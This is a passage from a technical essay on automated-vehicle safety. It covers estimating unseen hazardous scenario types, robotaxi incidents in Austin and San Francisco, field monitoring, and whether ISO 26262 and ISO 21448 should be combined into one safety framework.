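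Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, point out that merging types of situation can only make coverage look better. They count types with too few examples as well as types with none, which suits engineers who need several examples of a problem to fix it and test the fix. Using data from motion sensors worn by two people, they divided 14 activities in stages into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, and the share of poorly covered situations rose at each stage. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the situations a device would meet were of types with fewer than five examples. That figure doesn't apply to driving, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on how finely situations are divided.

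Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) accept that someone can always find a new type of scenario, so in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* they estimate how much data would very probably contain every type above a chosen frequency. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this method to three-second drone-filmed scenes of German motorways. They used a neural network to sort the scenes into categories, added one hypothetical undiscovered category, and simulated how many scenes it takes to see every category at least once, with 95% confidence.

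| Frequency of the undiscovered category | Scenes needed with 64 known categories | Scenes needed with 253 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 296,292 |

In the top row, finer sorting raises the requirement ninefold because some of the 253 categories are rarer than 1 in 1,000. In the bottom row, the undiscovered category is by far the rarest, and the requirement is close to the 300,000 that the 3/r rule gives. Roßberg and colleagues call the figures approximate because they could run only a fraction of the simulations needed for full precision.

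The method assumes that only one category is missing, so it fails when there is a heavy tail of many rare categories. If there were 100,000 undiscovered categories, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a collection of 300,000 scenes would still lack about 5,000 of them. The dataset would count as complete, but about one scene in 20 on the road would belong to one of the missing categories.

Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the repairs for earlier failures would not have prevented it, and I would recommend this definition to a car maker. Failures that endanger two different pedestrians are then of the same type if the same software change protects both. The count therefore reflects how much work remains. This definition is harder to apply than a list of labels, because engineers have to test each old repair against each new event. They should settle on the rule before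 they start counting.

### The Californian disengagements of 2021

The disengagement reports that companies file in California come closest to a public record of such events during testing. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. Hanselaar and colleagues report that 69% of these came from functional insufficiencies and 14% from faults. The rest include reports too vague to classify and cases in which the system correctly switched itself off.

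These figures describe test cars of five years ago, with drivers on board, and come from reports the companies worded themselves. Fu and colleagues counted a disengagement as a fault only if the company clearly reported it as one, which may have kept the 14% low. They therefore also watched 32 public videos of road tests, just over ten hours in all, and found 71 driving situations with a wrong output. In 62 of them, a collision or another dangerous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or other people had behaved differently. People tend to publish the interesting parts of a drive, so 62 out of 71 is not a rate for ordinary driving.

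Fu and colleagues sorted the wrong outputs into 16 types, such as a missed object, a ghost object and a wrong map. The list is useful for designing monitors, but it can't show how much is still unknown because the types are too broad. "Missed object", for example, would cover the pedestrian in the fog and every other person a car has failed to see. If engineers sorted the roughly 1,700 insufficiencies of 2021 into these types, hardly any type would appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be practically zero.

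### School buses and a power cut

Unexpected problems in driverless service become public through news stories, investigations and recalls, but some of them could have been predicted. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many of the situations that trouble robotaxis are too common to count as edge cases, citing the difficulties Waymo's cars have had around school buses.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes one such event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A robotaxi and three cars with human drivers passed a school bus that had stopped with its red lights and stop signs showing. The robotaxi had sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance. Koopman classes the incident as triggered by the remote assistant.

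In ISO 21448 terms, the bus with its signals on was the triggering condition. The car's inability to answer the question by itself was a performance insufficiency, and the procedure that let one person's advice send the car past the bus was an insufficiency of specification. The question shows that the developers knew about this situation, so it was a known hazardous scenario, and no estimate of unseen types would have covered it.

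Another sensor, such as radar, would have helped little because it can't detect whether a red light is flashing. A second camera-based classifier might have recognised the signals. The better candidate is a simple checker that prevents the car from passing a stopped school bus unless the car has established that the signals are off. The car would sometimes wait behind parked buses, which seems acceptable where children may be crossing.

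The other case is a December power outage in San Francisco. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and held up traffic across the city. The outage was the triggering condition, and the insufficiency lay in how the cars and the service behind them coped with conditions changing across a whole district at once. A second channel or a checker would not have helped much, because both are meant to stop a car that might do something dangerous, and these cars had already stopped. They needed a way to keep driving, or at least to get out of the road.

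The outage also violates the assumption that events are independent. If 300 cars stall in one evening and an analyst adds 300 events of a single type to the record of 2,000, the estimated chance of something new falls from 2% to 1.7%. The fleet then appears better prepared just after meeting a situation it could not handle. The analyst should count the outage as one event.

Developers could have imagined both conditions before release, since school buses run every school day and cities sometimes lose power. The gap in Tempe also involved something familiar.

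### Monitoring after release

Some engineers regard the monitoring that Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires after sale as the main defence against unknown scenarios. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee, who work at the supplier Bosch, compare such scenarios to an undiscovered third planet that disturbs the orbits of two known ones. Measuring the known planets more precisely does not help, because the model leaves out the third. Gansch and Adee argue that redundancy can hardly cope with this kind of ignorance, because designers can build in only what they know, and that observation in the field is better suited to it.

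Hanselaar and colleagues partly disagree because a second channel built differently can catch an error that nobody foresaw. It can protect a person the first time the error occurs, whereas field observation starts only after an event. But redundancy doesn't help when every channel lacks the same rule, such as how to behave when a district loses power.

To find new cases, a fleet needs signals that pick out a few minutes from millions of hours. Hard braking, requests for remote help and minimal risk manoeuvres are obvious ones. Hanselaar and colleagues add disagreement between channels, because there is no driver on board to notice mistakes. Engineers can then reproduce the event in simulation, vary it, change the software and update every car. Monitoring also has to last as long as the cars do, because traffic in five or ten years will differ from the traffic they were designed for.

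All these signals miss a pedestrian whom every channel overlooks and the car happens not to hit. This matters for the statistics because, when an automatic labeller marks which sessions contain failures, Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every real failure has some chance of a proper check. Otherwise a whole class of failures could be missing from every count.

A manufacturer can meet this condition by having people review a random sample of ordinary drives, including those in which nothing seemed to happen. Unlike the car, reviewers know what happened next. If the camera first detects a pedestrian at 12 m, they can go back through the recording and find that he was in view from 60 m. The approach is affordable if a cheap labeller does most of the labelling. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one such arrangement cut the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896, though it needed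 almost three times as many sessions.

Fixing one problem can also leave a similar one in place. Hanselaar and colleagues mention a study that improved a pedestrian detector. The study's first figure shows a half-hidden pedestrian whom the improved detector misses.

Koopman doubts that repairs will ever catch up with the unknown scenarios. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", because a car that detects a situation it can't handle can request help from a person instead of waiting for a software update. He adds that the industry needs to get serious about how well this works. The Austin case supports both points, since the car did request help but still passed the bus.

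### Two readings of the record

All this can be read favourably, as the process working as intended. On this view, what matters is how quickly a manufacturer finds and repairs the problems that remain at release, and Waymo's fleet has injury rates far below those of human drivers while it is still finding them.

On the other reading, passengers, pedestrians and schoolchildren are the first to encounter the unknown scenarios, as test drivers used to be, and each repair shows that the car was on the road with the problem. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* makes a related criticism of safety standards in general, which concentrate on identified hazards and retain assumptions from when a human supervised the vehicle.

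We can decide between these readings by tracking how often new types of surprise appear, but not by counting repairs, since both a diligent search and a badly prepared car raise that count. Suppose a fleet of each of Koopman's two cars drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's present pace, and engineers repair each new type of surprise as soon as it appears. The fleet with 100 types would meet about 86 of them in the first year and 12 in the second. The fleet with 100,000 types would meet about 200 new ones each year. Two years of counts would clearly distinguish the fleets, even though both start with the same rate of surprises.

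| What a company would have to publish | The process is working | The public is doing the testing |
|---|---|---|
| New types of hazardous event per million miles | Falls from year to year | Stays level |
| Events of a type already repaired | Rare | Keep occurring |
| Where each type first appeared | Mostly in simulation or with a test driver on board | Mostly in driverless service |
| Misses found in random samples of ordinary drives | Few, and mostly of known types | Many that no alarm had picked out |

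Crash totals don't provide this information. The cases from Austin and San Francisco count somewhat against the favourable reading, because a search before release could have covered both conditions, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. The figures would also have to be separate for each city and kind of road. A company that expands into a snowy area will encounter new types of hazardous scenario there even if its car has become safer everywhere else, and a company that keeps its fleet on familiar streets can report a falling rate without having learned anything about hazards elsewhere.

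## Should faults and insufficiencies share one safety argument?

A fleet that records every unnecessary hard braking collects events with different causes. Werling and colleagues name four: a software bug, a flipped bit in the hardware, a classification error by a learned component, and the error left after a filter smooths the sensor data. Each time, the car behaves the same way and puts the driver behind in the same danger. But ISO 26262 covers the first two causes and ISO 21448 covers the other two, so manufacturers have to coordinate two sets of safety work for one car. BMW's engineers want a single framework for Level 3 and above.

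### The case for two frameworks

The two standards share a goal. The introduction to ISO 21448 states that a car is acceptably safe only if neither failures nor insufficiencies cause unreasonable risk. ISO treats failures and insufficiencies in separate standards because they need different measures.

To protect against flipped bits, engineers can run the same program on two processors and compare the results. If the results differ, one processor has made an error. This doesn't help when the program fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, because both processors produce the same wrong result. A radar may detect the pedestrian, but it can't correct a flipped bit in the brake controller.

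The aims also differ, since engineers remove the bugs they find but can only limit how often a detector misses something. If one framework treated both as rates, a manufacturer with an excellent detector could use the spare allowance for failures to excuse careless programming. An auditor would struggle to object because, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge, no statistical method for measuring software reliability is broadly accepted. ISO 26262 avoids the problem by prescribing working methods that have succeeded in past projects.

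BMW's engineers accept treating faults and insufficiencies separately up to Level 2. In their lane-keeping example, the steering limiter falls under ISO 26262 at its strictest grade, and the gentle drifts that remain fall under ISO 21448.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Engineers grade each hazard on three scales: severity (S1 to S3), exposure to the situation (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The standard's table then gives the ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same result:

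| Sum | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management) |

BMW's scenario of a partly blocked lane is rated S3, E2 and C3, which makes it ASIL B. For software, an ASIL determines how rigorously engineers have to specify, review and test. For hardware, it also limits the rate of random failures, to about 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D. An ASIL doesn't set how often a detector may miss an obstacle, so a moderate-sounding ASIL B can apply to a scenario in which the car may fail only once in 2 million encounters.

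High grades are expensive, so ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which redundant elements share a requirement and each needs a lower grade. For instance, two ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

### BMW's case for one framework

For most hazardous behaviours of a Level 3 system, engineers can't rule out any type of cause in advance. Werling and colleagues therefore analyse hazards once, without asking whether a fault or an insufficiency would cause them.

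The same architecture also protects against both faults and insufficiencies. If the lidar channel crashes because of a bug, the radar and camera can still outvote it, just as they can when the lidar misses an obstacle. Slowing down in heavy rain gives the car more time to deal with either problem. Two separate safety concepts would describe the same components twice, and engineers would have to keep the descriptions consistent after every change.

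Werling and colleagues also warn of gaps in responsibility between the standards. Suppose a worn lidar still has enough range in clear weather, and a new one has enough range in rain. The team responsible for faults tests the first case, and the team responsible for insufficiencies tests the second. Both tests pass, but neither team has tested a worn lidar in rain.

Like BMW, the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA sees a problem. Its presentation *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) lists dependencies and even conflicts between the requirements of ISO 26262 and related standards among the open challenges.

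However, BMW's framework is less unified than its aim suggests. It has one hazard analysis and one safety concept, but its simulation of the remaining risk covers only performance insufficiencies. Engineers handle bugs with the working methods of ISO 26262 and random hardware failures with a separate calculation. The simulated injury rate that BMW compares with human drivers therefore leaves out injuries caused by bugs. The safety factor in the comparison leaves some margin for these injuries, but the framework doesn't calculate how large that margin should be.

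### Redundancy that earns no relief

The strongest technical complaint is that BMW cannot use decomposition to lower the ASIL of its three channels, even though their vote protects the car from a software error in any one of them. Each channel has to keep the original ASIL B because it sometimes misses an obstacle.

An invented extension of BMW's example shows how much relief such channels might deserve. Each channel misses one blocked lane in 2,450, which gives the vote a failure rate of one in 2 million. Now suppose a software fault can also disable a channel completely. While one channel is disabled, the car brakes only if both of the others detect the obstacle, so the vote fails about once in 1,225 encounters. If p is the probability of an ordinary miss and q the probability that a given channel is disabled, faults add about

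3q × 2p = 6pq

to the failure probability. There are three channels that a fault could disable, and then two others that could miss the obstacle. If engineers allow faults to add a tenth to the permitted failure rate, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, the limits on q are:

| Design | How often a fault may disable a channel |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 20 million encounters |
| Three channels that sometimes miss | about 1 in 49,000 |
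| Three channels that never miss | about 1 in 7,700 |

Redundancy loosens the requirement on each imperfect channel's software by a factor of about 400, but ISO 26262 gives no credit for this. The rule has some basis, because the factor would be about six times larger if the channels never missed. The calculation also assumes that faults and misses are independent, but a bug in a library that all three channels use could disable them together.

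Werling and colleagues propose such a numerical analysis to quantify how software faults and performance limits interact. Its assumptions would need general agreement, for instance in a revised standard. Engineers would also have to relate q to an ASIL, and ISO 26262 gives no conversion for software. The paper points to IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, which assigns each integrity level a range of failure rates. Level 3, for example, corresponds to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

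A conversion would help with another mismatch, between the ASIL table and BMW's criterion of a positive risk balance. The ASIL table uses the same acceptable risk for every product and hazard, and its grades tend to rise with the hours a system is used each year. BMW's criterion differs on both points, so a system's ASIL can be stricter or looser than a comparison with human drivers would justify.

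### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It treats a dataset much like an engineered part, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and maintenance. It also covers limits on wrong outputs, confidence in training tools, and revalidating and reapproving a model after retraining. One annex reviews the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another discusses what counts as a software unit inside a neural network, which has no obvious equivalent of a subroutine that engineers can test separately.

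The missing specification is a harder problem than nondeterminism when applying ISO 26262 to machine learning. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) argues that ISO 8800 is needed because ISO 26262 assumes deterministic software and machine learning breaks this assumption. This is imprecise, since a trained detector can give the same output every time it receives the same image.

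ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't help developers derive error rates from the vehicle's acceptance criterion, because it assumes they have already done so. Werling and colleagues also point out that the document recommends the same methods at every ASIL. A developer of an ASIL D detector therefore gets no guidance on what to do beyond the work for an ASIL A detector.

### Standards for the whole vehicle

Two other documents address functional safety and SOTIF together for the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, drawing on functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The argument must cover faults as well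 as errors of perception and machine learning. Under UL 4600, developers can choose their own methods and use work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence.

A safety case that covers both faults and insufficiencies makes one team responsible for the worn lidar in the rain. It doesn't solve the decomposition problem, because the developer still has to justify a lower ASIL for each channel to an assessor who works to ISO 26262.

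The third edition of ISO 26262 could change that rule. According to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the edition was expected in 2027, would align with ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800, and would adapt its software requirements to machine learning. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies are due to begin a twelve-week vote on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guidelines volume. That draft's scope still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the separation from ISO 21448 will probably remain.

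ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* covers decomposition. The comment period on a working draft of its revision closed on 3 March 2026, and the draft keeps both decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures in its scope. The detailed requirements will determine whether imperfect channels qualify for decomposition. ISO is revising ISO 21448 at the same time, so the committees could agree on a common rule.

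### What regulators ask for

UN and EU rules distinguish the two kinds of hazard but require them to be assessed together. In UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which BMW's traffic-jam system had to meet, "functional safety" covers hazards from faults, and "operational safety" covers hazards from insufficiencies, outside disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must demonstrate both to the approval authority, whose assessors need to know ISO 26262 and the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448. The regulation also requires monitoring in the field. The UN has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, built around a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

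The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, use the same two terms. They also mention an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A single limit like this favours BMW's view because it covers all deaths, whether a bug or a missed pedestrian caused them.

*China stellt neue Vorschriften für automatisiertes und autonomes Fahren vor* (2026), a German trade report, describes China's draft national safety standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles. The industry ministry plans to replace its voluntary 2024 guidelines with this binding standard on 1 July 2027.

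In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior government approval. If a vehicle has a safety defect, NHTSA can order a recall. The law counts defects in performance, construction and components, so a recall doesn't depend on which ISO standard covers the cause.

### Evidence that would settle it

An experiment could resolve the dispute over decomposition. Engineers would replay recorded encounters through all three channels, disable one channel at a time with an injected fault, and count how often the vote fails. If the measured failure rates matched the calculated ones for several manufacturers' systems, ISO would have good reason to relax the requirements on imperfect channels somewhat. The committees would still have to agree on how much software reliability each ASIL represents.

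Accident and incident data are needed to determine whether two separate frameworks miss hazards. Besides sorting events into faults and insufficiencies, as Fu and colleagues did with the Californian disengagements, investigators would need to record events that required both, such as those caused by a worn lidar in rain, and check whether either safety analysis had covered the combination. If such events made up a noticeable share of serious incidents and neither analysis had covered them, manufacturers would have a strong reason to combine the frameworks. If they were rare, the main drawback of separate frameworks would be duplicated work.
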